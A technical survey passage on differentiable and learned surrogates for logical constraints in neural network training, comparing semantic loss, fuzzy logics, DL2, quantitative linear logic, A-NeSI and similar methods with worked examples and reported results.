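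On Sudoku boards with ten empty cells, this raised the share of correct solutions from 22.4% to 28.2%. On the Warcraft maps, valid routes rose from 76.6% to 79.0%. They also applied the loss to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a rule banning a list of slurs and profanities. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, an earlier method gave an average toxicity of 0.64. Combining it with the loss lowered this to 0.61, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

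The gains are small but consistent, and the same paper measures how faithful the approximation is. Near the sampled text, the approximate distribution differed from GPT-2's by 4.8 bits on average. Its entropy was 35 bits, compared with 81 for GPT-2, so it covers only a small part of what GPT-2 could write. A violation far from any sample has no effect on the loss until the model produces similar text.

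### What remains when the constraint is undecidable

Every method above assumes that a single complete assignment can be checked. Checking one Sudoku board is trivial, and the difficulty lies in the number of boards. If the network's output is a program and the constraint is that it halts, even one output may be impossible to check. *DPNL*'s proof of correctness requires an oracle that decides every complete assignment, and WeightME needs a solver that can find satisfying assignments, but neither exists for halting.

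One option is to replace the constraint with a decidable one. "Halts within 1,000 steps" concerns a finite computation, so a propositional formula can express it, and a circuit can in principle count the formula's satisfying assignments. The training signal is then faithful to the bounded rule, and the direction of its error is known in advance. The bounded rule accepts only programs that halt, but it wrongly rejects those that need more than 1,000 steps. For a rule such as "never divides by zero", the bounded version instead wrongly accepts programs that first fail after step 1,000. Systems that start from first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of a kind, usually make a similar change. As Maene and colleagues note, they replace general statements with their instances and count the satisfying assignments of the resulting propositional formula.

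The alternative is to keep the original constraint and work with bounds. Suppose a network gives probability 0.5 to a program seen to halt, 0.2 to one proven to loop forever, and 0.3 to one that nobody can settle. The probability of halting then lies between 0.5 and 0.8. *DPNL*'s bookkeeping extends to this case if the unsettled program stays in the unresolved part, and both bounds remain correct.

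However, the bounds no longer determine how to train on an unsettled program. Training on the lower bound treats the program as a violation. This never gives credit to a program that loops, but it steers the network away from good programs whose halting is hard to prove. The score-function estimator has the same effect if it counts every "unknown" as a failure. Training on the upper bound treats the unsettled program as acceptable, and the network could exploit this error to bring its loss to zero by writing only programs that no available method can decide. Training on the midpoint gives these programs half credit, which weakens the incentive to write them but doesn't remove it.

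More computation eventually closes the gap between the bounds when a constraint is decidable but slow to check, and the guarantee on the gradient tightens as the gap narrows. When the constraint is undecidable, running programs longer and adding new proof methods can settle more cases, but no amount of computation is certain to settle the next program the network writes.

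## The view that the formula can be rewritten as a smooth score

Differentiable logic replaces each "and", "or" and "not" in the formula with an arithmetic operation. These operations turn the network's outputs into a single number, which serves as the satisfaction signal. The designers of this surrogate choose the arithmetic by hand, and it needs no solver or circuit. The dispute is about how closely the number reflects whether the formula is true.

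### The translation rules

The oldest translations come from fuzzy logics, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The survey *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the three basic ones.

| Logic | x and y | x or y |
|---|---|---|
| Product | xy | x + y − xy |
| Gödel | min(x, y) | max(x, y) |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | min(1, x + y) |

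Training normally uses 1 − x for "not x". The traditional versions of Gödel and product logic, set out in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), instead make "not x" equal to 1 if x is 0 and to 0 otherwise. This is another step function with no useful slope. Logic Tensor Networks, a well-known system of this kind, apply fuzzy operations directly to the outputs of neural networks to turn statements about objects and their relations into a loss.

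DL2, which Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) designed for neural networks, turns comparisons between numbers into a loss. The loss is 0 when the formula is true and larger when the violation is worse.

| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
| t ≤ u | max(t − u, 0) |
| t ≠ u | a fixed penalty if t = u, otherwise 0 |
| φ and ψ | loss of φ + loss of ψ |
| φ or ψ | loss of φ × loss of ψ |

DL2 has no "not" operation. It moves each negation inwards until it reaches a comparison, so "not (t ≤ u)" becomes "u < t". In one of Fischer and colleagues' examples, an image classifier must be nearly certain whether a picture shows people, so the combined probability of "baby", "boy", "woman" and similar classes must be below ε or above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, a combined probability of 0.3 misses these bounds by 0.25 and 0.65, and the loss is their product, 0.1625.

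The table compares the logics on the earlier formula (a or b) and (not b or c), with outputs 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25 for a, b and c. *Scalable Regularization of Scene Graph Generation Models using Symbolic Theories* (2022) adapts DL2 to true-or-false outputs by giving a variable with value w the loss 1 − w and its negation the loss w. The table shows 1 minus the DL2 loss, so that higher is better in every row.

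| Score | Value | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slope for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.475 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.509 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| Gödel | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − DL2 loss | 0.475 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0.1 |

Product logic here is equivalent to the independence shortcut of the previous section. Its value is close to the exact value, but its slope for b has the wrong sign. Łukasiewicz logic raises b as strongly as a, because the second clause has reached its maximum of 1 and contributes no opposing gradient. Under Gödel logic, only a receives a gradient.

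DL2 matches the exact count here because the formula's two clauses never fail together. The first fails only when b is false, and the second only when b is true. For a formula made of clauses, the DL2 loss is the sum of each clause's probability of failing, which in this case equals the probability of a violation. Writing the first clause twice raises the loss from 0.525 to 0.975, although the rule is the same.

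### Two ways to write exclusive-or

The standard objection to these scores is that they depend on how the formula is written. For example, they can differ between two forms of exclusive-or, the rule that exactly one of x and y is true. The clause form is (x or y) and (not x or not y), and the case form is (x and not y) or (not x and y). Semantic loss is the same for both because they are equivalent.

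Under Łukasiewicz logic, the clause form simplifies to 1 − |x + y − 1| and the case form to |x − y|. *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks* (2020) plots the two side by side. When the outputs x and y are both 0.5, the clause form is completely true and the case form is completely false. The next table uses x = 0.8 and y = 0.6.

| Score | Clause form | Case form | Effect on x, clause form | Effect on x, case form |
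|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.44 | 0.44 | lowers it | lowers it |
| Product | 0.478 | 0.402 | lowers it | lowers it |
| Gödel | 0.4 | 0.4 | none | none |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.6 | 0.2 | lowers it | raises it |
| 1 − DL2 loss | 0.44 | 0.04 | lowers it | raises it |

With Łukasiewicz logic or DL2, the way the rule is written therefore determines whether training raises or lowers x. It can also make training stop before the network has settled on x or y. If both outputs start at 0.7, training with the Łukasiewicz clause form lowers them together to 0.5, where the score is perfect and its slope is zero.

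Adding the clauses (x or not y) and (not x or y) makes the rule impossible to satisfy. But when x and y are both one half, each of the four clauses has a Łukasiewicz score of 1, and so does their conjunction. *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier survey with almost the same title, warns that making a theory fuzzy can change properties such as satisfiability, depending on the connectives chosen.

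An engineer can run into this problem without rewriting anything by hand, because the program may simplify a formula before translating it. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), which expresses losses for training language models on human preferences as formulas, notes that the fuzzy loss depends on whether the program does this.

### The case for a cheap score

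The usual reply is that fuzzy logic may be more feasible to compute. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) describes this as a common argument, but adds that the resulting semantics is hard to interpret. Product logic sometimes avoids this drawback. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that the product score and semantic loss agree when no variable occurs twice. When variables repeat, the product score is not guaranteed to approximate semantic loss well, which is consistent with its uneven results in the previous section's gradient comparison.

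Differentiable logics can also express constraints that a count over true-or-false assignments cannot. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a network that generates images of galaxies. Physics requires the total brightness of the output to equal that of the input, which DL2 expresses as a single comparison.

A third argument is that labels and rules can both be written as logical formulas. *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) treats each labelled example as a formula and the training set as the conjunction of these formulas, to which constraints can be added. Under product logic, the negative logarithm of the truth value of a conjunction of labels is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. On this view, adding a constraint term extends standard training.

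Logical equivalence may also be a poor guide to what trains well. In the experiments of *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), the best combination of fuzzy operators took its "and", "or" and "implies" from unrelated logics and gave up many equivalences. The balance of the gradients mattered more. For the rule "if it is a raven, it is black", with the network giving 0.3 to "raven" and 0.2 to "black", the product score has a slope of 0.3 for "black" and −0.8 for "raven". Training therefore mostly lowers the network's output for "raven", which satisfies the rule vacuously. An implication designed in the study to balance the two slopes outperformed the others. This supports tuning the operators, but it is weak evidence against the exclusive-or objection. No variable repeats in the raven rule, so semantic loss has the same imbalance.

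### Adequacy

Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, say that a translation should be adequate, meaning that the loss is low if and only if the network satisfies the constraint.

Fischer and colleagues prove that the DL2 loss is exactly 0 if and only if the constraint holds. Capucci and colleagues object that in practice the loss is never exactly 0, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the constraint can be from holding when the loss is close to 0. For example, if two comparisons joined by "or" both fail by 0.01, the loss is only 0.0001.

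Łukasiewicz logic lacks the first half because even a perfect score does not guarantee that the formula holds, as the contradiction above shows. Affeldt and colleagues also list it as inadequate. Product and Gödel logic reach a perfect score only when the formula holds. For the second half, suppose a constraint has ten requirements and the network gives each a value of 0.9, so that all ten round to true. The Gödel score is 0.9, the product score 0.35 and the Łukasiewicz score 0. The DL2 loss is 1, the same as for nine certain requirements and one that is completely false.

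Gödel logic does best on this test because, with "not" computed as 1 − x, its score for any formula is above one half exactly when the rounded outputs satisfy that formula (leaving aside outputs of exactly one half). Its weakness is that the gradient is usually nonzero for only one output at a time.

A theorem by Varnai and Dimarogonas explains why no logic has every advantage. They proved that no "and" operation on the real numbers can have all three of these properties: "x and x" equals x, grouping does not matter, and improving either side always improves the result. They called the last property shadow-lifting. Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting. DL2 lacks the first property, so repeating a clause changes its loss. STL, the logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas adapted from a language for specifying signals over time, lacks the second, so grouping can change its result.

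Quantitative linear logic (QLL) also gives up the first property, but by a controlled amount. It builds on linear logic, which treats assumptions as resources that a proof cannot freely copy. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use scores from −∞ to +∞, where lower is truer and anything up to 0 counts as true:

x or y = −(1/p) log(e^(−px) + e^(−py))

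x and y = (1/p) log(e^(px) + e^(py))

not x = −x

As the hardness p grows, "or" approaches the minimum and "and" approaches the maximum. At any finite p, the score has a nonzero slope with respect to both inputs. For "and" with scores of −1 and 2 and p = 1, the result is 2.05, with slopes of 0.05 and 0.95, so most of the gradient goes to the requirement that fails. QLL gives both forms of exclusive-or the same score for every p. Other equivalent formulas can get different scores. For example, "x and x" scores (1/p) log 2 higher than x.

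Capucci and colleagues prove an adequacy theorem for QLL that covers every value of the loss. They define the degree of satisfaction as e^(−loss), so it rises whenever the loss falls, and show that it equals the degree to which their proof system can prove the specification. But this degree is defined through the loss itself, and the theorem does not establish that a yes-or-no constraint holds.

For yes-or-no constraints, Flinkow and colleagues prove that the formula holds exactly when its score is at most 0, but only in the limit of infinite p, where "and" and "or" become the true maximum and minimum. Training uses a finite p, so each connective can be off by up to (1/p) log 2, or 0.139 at p = 5. If two alternatives both fail by 0.1, their soft "or" is −0.039, which counts as true. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proven a bound linking the training loss to the hard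 constraint. *Modal Logic Neural Networks* addresses the same problem by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each formula, with soft operators chosen so that each errs in a known direction.

### "For all inputs"

Many constraints concern inputs that are not in the training set. For example, a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel of an image changes by at most ε. No computer can score every such image, so Fischer and colleagues replace "for all" with a search for the worst case:

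minimise over the network: average over training images of [largest constraint loss within ε of the image]

At each training step, an adversary starts near a training image and uses projected gradient descent to search for a violation. It moves the pixels along the gradient and returns any that leave the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The optimizer then updates the network's weights to lower the loss at the image found.

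The adversary follows the gradient, so it can stop at a local maximum and miss a worse violation elsewhere. A low loss at the worst image found therefore doesn't prove that the constraint holds for every image it covers. The adequacy theorem for QLL has the same limit, because it applies only to the formula at a given input, and "for all" still depends on the search.

Flinkow and colleagues measured how much the search misses. They trained small classifiers with each logic and attacked them by gradient search. They then ran Marabou, an exact verifier, on a random subset of the test images, allowing 30 seconds per image. These are their results for handwritten digits with ε = 0.2, averaged over five training runs.

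| Training | Accuracy | Search found no violation | Verifier proved the constraint | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gödel | 97.5% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Product | 97.6% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Łukasiewicz | 97.6% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| DL2 | 97.1% | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| STL | 97.7% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| QLL | 96.1% | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |

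Networks trained with the fuzzy logics appear to satisfy the constraint best when an attack searches for violations, but they are among the worst under verification, where the verifier found a violation near almost every image it checked. Attack results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a logic here.

Flinkow and colleagues attribute much of this to flat regions. In the fuzzy logics and DL2, the loss is flat once the constraint holds, so a search that starts at a satisfying image has no slope to follow towards a nearby violation. In QLL and STL, the score keeps changing below 0. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DL2, because Flinkow and colleagues maximise the loss of the constraint itself, whereas Fischer and colleagues' own adversary minimises the loss of the negated constraint, which does have a slope at satisfying images.

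QLL also did best on a constraint that separates clothing from footwear. The verifier proved this constraint for 87.2% of images with QLL, according to the table of results (the figure in the introduction is 97.4%), and for 31.0% with DL2. The constraint in the third task was an exclusive-or. Given a picture of a die, the network had to predict exactly one face from each opposite pair. The verifier proved this for 14.7% of images with QLL, 5.9% with Łukasiewicz logic, 3.2% with DL2 and 6.2% when the network was trained without any constraint.

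The evidence for QLL is promising but limited. Its 46.0% result has a standard deviation of 23.2 points across the five runs, and Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative. It is also unclear whether the new connectives explain QLL's advantage. On a simpler constraint with no "and" or "or", QLL and STL both reached 93.4%, compared with 24.2% for DL2, so part of the advantage comes from the range of the scores.

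### Proving the translation correct

A translation can also fail because of a mistake in the mathematics or the code. Affeldt and colleagues formalised seven logics, including all those above except QLL, in the proof assistant Rocq. In doing so, they found errors in their own earlier work, where comparisons did not always stay between 0 and 1 as fuzzy logic requires. They also found that the original argument for shadow-lifting in STL left out some cases.

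Chevallier and Whyte (2022), in *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to generate the code that computes the loss and its derivative during training. Isabelle generates this code from definitions whose properties they have proved. Their constraints concern movement over time, such as "keep the cup upright until it is above the bowl". They had found that the code of the earlier system they extended defined "not equal" differently from that system's paper and left out part of the loss for "until".

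Their loss for "until" works backwards from the last time step:

loss now = min(loss of "above the bowl" now, max(loss of "upright" now, loss of the rest))

Suppose the loss for "above the bowl" is 0.5, 0.2 and 0 at three successive steps, and the cup tips at the second step with a loss of 0.3. The total loss is 0 at the third step, min(0.2, max(0.3, 0)) = 0.2 at the second, and min(0.5, max(0, 0.2)) = 0.2 at the first. The smallest repair is to reach the bowl one step earlier, and gradient descent moves toward that repair.

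Training replaces the minimum and maximum with soft versions. The central theorem states that the loss tends to 0 as the softness tends to 0 if and only if the movement satisfies the constraint. The theorem applies to real numbers, whereas the generated program uses floating-point arithmetic. It also covers only finite sequences of steps, so "the program eventually halts" can be written in this language only as "it halts within the recorded steps", which is the bounded rule of the previous section. Smooth connectives do not remove undecidability, because each basic statement still needs a value.

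### Checking the rounded output

A straight-through estimator keeps the yes-or-no check and changes only the gradient. In *Injecting Logical Constraints into Neural Networks via Straight-Through Estimators*, Yang, Lee and Park (2022) round each output to 0 or 1 and evaluate the clauses on the rounded values. When they compute the gradient, they treat rounding as if it left the output unchanged, so its slope is 1 instead of 0.

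If a is lowered to 0.4 in the running example, all three outputs round to false. The clause (a or b) then fails, and its loss, (1 − a)(1 − b), has a slope of −1 for both variables at the rounded values, which pushes a and b up equally. A second term strengthens the current values in clauses that already hold, here (not b or c), so it pushes b and c down. With the two clauses weighted equally, the network raises a, leaves b unchanged and lowers c. The exact gradient would also raise a, but would lower b and raise c slightly.

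The method stores the clauses as a matrix, so graphics processors can quickly handle many examples at once. Yang and colleagues report that it scales significantly better than methods that compile circuits or call solvers. Rounding makes the result independent of how the formula is written, because equivalent formulas always give the same result when their variables are 0 or 1. The gradient still depends on the clauses, and in the earlier comparison on competition formulas, the straight-through gradient was much further from the exact gradient than the product score's gradient was. The method also requires explicit clauses, which a simulator or a compiler does not provide.

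## The view that the check itself can be learned

Semantic loss and differentiable logic both need the constraint as an explicit formula, but a learned surrogate needs only a program or person that can check examples. Because the surrogate is usually a neural network, it runs quickly and has a gradient. Its advocates accept that it will sometimes be wrong, as long as its errors are small enough and of the right kind for training to work.

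### The recipe

Most methods of this kind follow the same algorithm:

1. Draw candidate outputs, such as lists of probabilities that the network might produce.
2. Run the slow, exact check on each candidate and record the result as its label.
3. Fit a surrogate model to the labelled candidates.
4. Freeze the surrogate, or keep updating it with new candidates as the network changes.
5. Feed the network's outputs into the surrogate and adjust the network along the surrogate's gradient.

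The last step uses the chain rule. If s is the surrogate's score, P the network's output and θ its parameters, then

∂s/∂θ = ∂s/∂P × ∂P/∂θ

The exact check does not appear in this formula, so any error in the surrogate's slope passes directly into the network's update.

Training a surrogate on sampled candidates relies on those candidates resembling the outputs the network will later produce. The sample must also include both candidates that satisfy the constraint and candidates that violate it. If satisfying candidates are very rare, a surrogate that always returns zero fits the labels almost perfectly.

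Labelling examples assumes that the check finishes. For a constraint such as "this program halts", only programs that someone can show to halt or run forever receive labels, and these may differ systematically from the rest. The learned model also makes ordinary machine learning errors, because it has limited capacity and sees a limited number of examples.

A frozen surrogate must stay accurate as the network's outputs change. Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates*, instead fit surrogates only around the current settings of a physics simulator. Momeni, Uhlich and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Surrogates for Gradient-based Black-box Optimization*, describe both frozen and updated surrogates. An updated surrogate has to be accurate only along the optimisation's path, so it needs fewer simulator runs in total, but those runs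 have to happen during training.

A surrogate can also have a smaller role. Momeni and colleagues compute the value with the real simulator and use the surrogate only for the gradient. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) distinguishes replacement, where the surrogate supplies something the optimiser relies on, such as the gradient, from assistance, where it only proposes extra candidates. A bad gradient moves the solution in the wrong direction, but a bad proposal only wastes one run of the check, because the optimiser keeps a candidate only if it improves the true objective enough.

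### Value error and gradient error

A learned surrogate can have nearly the right value but the wrong slope, as can the partly compiled circuits of Dierckx and colleagues. In the running example, with b fixed at 0.1 and c at 0.25, the exact probability that the formula holds is 0.025 + 0.9a. Here are two imperfect surrogates for it.

| Surrogate | Largest value error | Slope for a |
|---|---|---|
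| Exact probability | 0 | 0.9 |
| Exact probability + 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Exact probability + 0.01 sin(200a) | 0.01 | between −1.1 and 2.9 |

The surrogate that is always 0.3 too high has the correct slope. The one with a slight ripple is never off by more than 0.01, yet at some values of a its slope would push a down instead of up. Real surrogates do not ripple this regularly, but the usual fitting procedure penalises only errors in value, so it does little to prevent ripples between training examples.

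Momeni and colleagues therefore fit differences instead of values. For each training point x and each of its nearest neighbours x′, their loss compares the change in the true function F with the change in the surrogate F̂:

|(F(x) − F(x′)) − (F̂(x) − F̂(x′))|

A constant offset cancels out of this expression. They show that for close neighbours, minimising the loss amounts to matching the slopes. Using this loss requires no extra runs of the simulator. On a simulated network of coupled oscillators, after 200 optimisation steps, the surrogate fitted to values reached 0.131, the one fitted to differences 0.081, and the exact gradient 0.048 (lower is better). *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* uses a related remedy, a Sobolev-type loss, which compares slopes as well as values.

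Both remedies suit simulators whose output changes smoothly. If the check returns only yes or no, most neighbouring points have the same label, so the differences between their labels are zero. The surrogate then needs a smoother target, such as the probability that the constraint holds.

### How A-NeSI learns to count

van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NESI*, use that probability as the target. Their main task is the addition problem from earlier, where the digit classifier's only labels are sums. Given images of a 5 and an 8 and the label 13, exact inference adds up the probabilities of all six pairs of digits that sum to 13. For two 15-digit numbers, it would have to go through about 10¹⁵ possibilities for each example.

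A-NeSI replaces this sum with a neural network called the prediction model. Its input is a belief, the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to each possible digit in each image. Its output is a probability for each possible sum. Training the prediction model takes four steps:

1. Draw a random belief P.
2. Draw one definite digit for each image according to P.
3. Add the digits with ordinary arithmetic to get a sum y.
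4. Adjust the prediction model to give y a higher probability when its input is P.

The label is the outcome of a single draw, so A-NeSI never has to compute the exact count. In the running example, the formula holds in 47.5% of random draws, so a model trained on many draws has the lowest average loss when it outputs 0.475, which is the weighted model count. Fitting the model takes care of averaging over all possibilities, which is the slow part of the calculation.

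The digit classifier then trains on the loss −log q(y | P), where q is the prediction model, y is the labelled sum and P is the classifier's belief. Unlike the REINFORCE gradient, the gradient of this loss has no sampling noise, but it is biased because the prediction model is only approximately right.

The random beliefs come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, which A-NeSI repeatedly fits to the classifier's 2,500 most recent beliefs. Training the prediction model directly on those beliefs works badly, partly because 15-digit numbers have about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums but only 2,000 training examples. An untrained classifier also gives nearly the same probability to every digit, and a prediction model trained only on such beliefs learns to ignore its input. A-NeSI therefore adds a penalty term that keeps the distribution broad.

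The prediction model outputs the sum one digit at a time. For 15-digit numbers this takes 152 output values instead of one for each possible sum. It also makes the problem easier to learn, since the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

An optional explanation model works backwards from the sum to the digits. If the sum is 13, it should give high probability to pairs such as 5 and 8 when the belief supports them. Its training loss is

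(log [q(w, y | P) / p(w | P)])²

where w is the drawn list of digits, q is the joint probability under the two models, and p is the true probability of w, a simple product. A hand-written program called a symbolic pruner can remove impossible choices as the explanation model works. For a sum of 13, it rules out 0 to 3 as the first digit, because no second digit could make up the difference. Once the first digit is 5, it leaves only 8.

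The same design can handle a constraint on the network's own output. The prediction model estimates the probability that a random draw satisfies the constraint, and the negative logarithm of this estimate approximates semantic loss. Van Krieken and colleagues warn that training is hard when the constraint is very strict, because random draws almost never satisfy it. They suggest splitting the constraint into parts that the model can learn separately, or drawing from the explanation model with the pruner switched on.

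### What A-NeSI achieved

The table gives the percentage of correct sums on new images. The reference row is what a digit classifier with 99% accuracy would achieve.

| Method | 1 digit | 2 digits | 4 digits | 15 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (exact) | 97.2 | 95.2 | timed out | timed out |
| DeepStochLog | 97.9 | 96.4 | 92.7 | timed out |
| Embed2Sym | 97.6 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 60.5 |
| A-NeSI, classifier plus real addition | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.6 | 75.9 |
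| A-NeSI, prediction model's own answer | 97.7 | 96.0 | 92.5 | 54.7 |
| A-NeSI without the Dirichlet distribution | 76.5 | 95.7 | 44.6 | 0.03 |
| Reference | 98.0 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 74.0 |

In the 15-digit column, the surrogate had value error, but gradient error did little harm. The prediction model's own answers were right only 54.7% of the time, but the classifier that learned from its gradients reached 75.9% when ordinary arithmetic did the adding. A surrogate can therefore guide training well enough even if it is too inaccurate to replace the check afterwards. The choice of candidates also matters a great deal, since accuracy on 15-digit sums fell to almost zero in the row where only the Dirichlet distribution was removed.

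In the visual Sudoku task, the network classifies grids as valid or invalid after training on 200 grids. On 4 × 4 grids, A-NeSI reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for exact inference and 51.5% for an ordinary convolutional network. On 9 × 9 grids, the compiler had not produced a circuit after four hours. A-NeSI reached 62.2% on these grids, while the other methods stayed near 51%, about the level of guessing.

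The gain on 9 × 9 grids comes from breaking the rule into pairs, as the product shortcut does, and not from learning something hard to compute. The prediction model here estimates only whether two given cells differ, and A-NeSI combines the estimates as if they were independent. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is wrong, though sufficient to train the classifier. The probability that two cells differ is one minus the sum, over all digits, of the probability that both cells contain that digit, and a line of code can calculate this exactly, with a gradient.

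The path-finding task is a harder test. The network takes a map from Warcraft II and estimates the cost of crossing each tile, but its training labels give only the cheapest routes. The exact program is Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Van Krieken and colleagues trained the prediction model, a convolutional network, on about 37 million of the algorithm's solutions for 12 × 12 maps, which took 23 hours. They then froze this model and used it to train the tile network.

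| Method | 12 × 12 maps | 30 × 30 maps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 23.0% | 0.0% |
| REINFORCE with a variance-reducing baseline | 43.8% | 12.6% |
| A-NeSI | 94.6% | 17.1% |
| A-NeSI and REINFORCE together | 99.0% | 67.6% |
| I-MLE | 97.2% | 93.7% |

A-NeSI alone mostly failed on the larger maps, which Van Krieken and colleagues attribute to gradient bias from an inaccurate prediction model. The model also had only about 7 million solutions to learn from, because running Dijkstra's algorithm on maps this large had become the bottleneck. Adding REINFORCE helped a lot, probably because its gradient is not biased. The combination was still unreliable, with six of the ten runs scoring above 93% and the others stuck around 25%.

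I-MLE did best on the larger maps without using a learned surrogate; it builds its gradient from calls to the solver. The comparison is not exact, because I-MLE predicts continuous costs instead of choosing among five fixed ones. Still, there may be little reason to learn a surrogate for a solver as fast as Dijkstra's algorithm.

### A network that counts for any formula

The prediction model in A-NeSI works for only one problem. *Learning to Reason* (Abboud, Ceylan and Lukasiewicz, 2020) trains a single network, Neural#DNF, to estimate the weighted model count of any formula in disjunctive normal form, which is a list of "and" clauses joined by "or", such as (b and c) or (not b and a).

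Exact counting is #P-hard for these formulas too, but approximation is easier than for general formulas. Making any one clause true satisfies the whole formula, so a sampler can produce satisfying assignments directly. The KLM algorithm of Karp, Luby and Madras uses this to estimate the count with a guaranteed error, in time proportional to the number of variables times the number of clauses. Abboud and colleagues used KLM to label roughly 100,000 random formulas with 50 to 5,000 variables. The labels are therefore approximate, with a relative error of at most 10% in 95% of cases.

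Neural#DNF is a graph neural network with a node for each variable and its negation, a node for each clause and one node for the whole formula. Each node holds 128 numbers. In each of eight rounds, information passes from the variables through the clauses to the formula node and back, and every node updates its numbers. After the last round, the formula node outputs an estimate of the logarithm of the count and a measure of its uncertainty. If clause length is bounded, the running time grows linearly with the size of the formula.

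On 13,080 new formulas of similar size, the estimate was within 0.02 of KLM's in 87.37% of cases and within 0.1 in 99.95%. These figures somewhat overstate the network's accuracy, because Abboud and colleagues report that counts are close to zero for clauses of 13 or more variables, and such formulas make up about half of the set. A program that always returned zero would do well on them. Maene and colleagues' objection to absolute error applies here too, since an estimate of 0.01 for a true count of 10⁻⁶ would badly distort semantic loss. However, Neural#DNF trains on logarithms, so its relative accuracy may be better than these thresholds can show. Abboud and colleagues measured only the counts, and did not test whether Neural#DNF's gradients are good enough to train another network.

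### A learned boundary for a robot's reach

In one case from robotics, only the sign of the surrogate's output matters. A humanoid robot planning its steps has to choose positions that its feet and hands can reach. The exact check is inverse kinematics, which searches for joint angles that put a hand or foot in the required position without exceeding joint limits or making the robot collide with itself. This search is slow, and a planner has to repeat it many times.

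Murooka, Kumagai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Differentiable Reachability Maps for Optimization-based Humanoid Motion Generation*, train a classifier f on random positions labelled by inverse kinematics, with y = 1 for reachable and y = −1 for unreachable. The training loss for a position x is

log(1 + e^(−y f(x)))

which is small when f(x) has the same sign as the label and is far from zero. The planner then requires f(x) ≥ 0 at every step. It does not train a network, but it uses the surrogate's gradient in the same way to improve a planned motion.

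Murooka and colleagues measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true reachable regions divided by their union. For a standard industrial arm, a neural network scored 96.9% in a plane and 96.8% for positions in three dimensions. The score fell to 89.3% when orientation was included, even with 500,000 training examples. Most errors lay near the boundary, where a planner is likely to end up if the target is out of reach.

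A classifier can give the correct sign without giving a useful gradient. Murooka and colleagues also trained support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, and found that their output was nearly constant far outside the reachable region. The output there is correctly negative, but its gradient is close to zero, so the planner can't use it to find the way back. They limited the size of each step so that the planner stays near the boundary.

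Learning a distance instead of a yes-or-no answer addresses the same problem. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (Michaux, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict the distance between an obstacle and the whole volume a robot arm sweeps through during a movement. This distance changes even when the obstacle is far away, so it has a slope where a classifier's output may be flat.

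### The case for learning the check

The most common argument for a learned surrogate is that, over many checks, it saves more time than it takes to build. In one of Murooka and colleagues' tests, with a simple two-joint arm, labelling 10,000 positions took 8 seconds, or 0.8 milliseconds each, and training the neural network took 9.9 seconds. Each prediction then took 0.04 milliseconds. At those speeds the surrogate saves time overall after about 24,000 checks, a number that a training run or a planner can easily exceed.

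Abboud and colleagues make a similar argument against compiling circuits. A circuit must be recompiled whenever the formula changes, whereas a trained counter can take a new formula immediately. The argument is weaker if the check is fast or the surrogate is used only a few times. On the small Warcraft maps, 23 hours of preparation served ten training runs of one pass each.

Advocates also point out that a surrogate provides a gradient where none existed. Van Krieken and colleagues allow A-NeSI to imitate a program of any form, including one with loops, sorting or a call to an external solver, because A-NeSI uses only the program's inputs and outputs. Momeni and colleagues extend the argument to physical equipment, such as optical systems, for which there may be no known exact equations to differentiate.

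The most ambitious claim for learned surrogates is that they can handle problems exact solvers cannot. A-NeSI's results on 15-digit sums support this, since no exact method in the comparison could handle them. But checking any single possibility in that task took only an addition, and A-NeSI would have no labels if even that check were infeasible. Van Krieken and colleagues also expect difficulty when the variables depend strongly on one another, the program has less structure than addition, or the problem grows.

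### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language have no exact check, even for a single output. Only an expert can judge whether each step follows. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate the expert's judgment, then used it to train another model to write proofs.

They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics competitions and had a language model write proofs for them. Experts graded a sample, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and the training makes those with higher rewards more likely. It had to list the problems in a proof and then give a score s′, and its reward was

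1 − |s′ − s|

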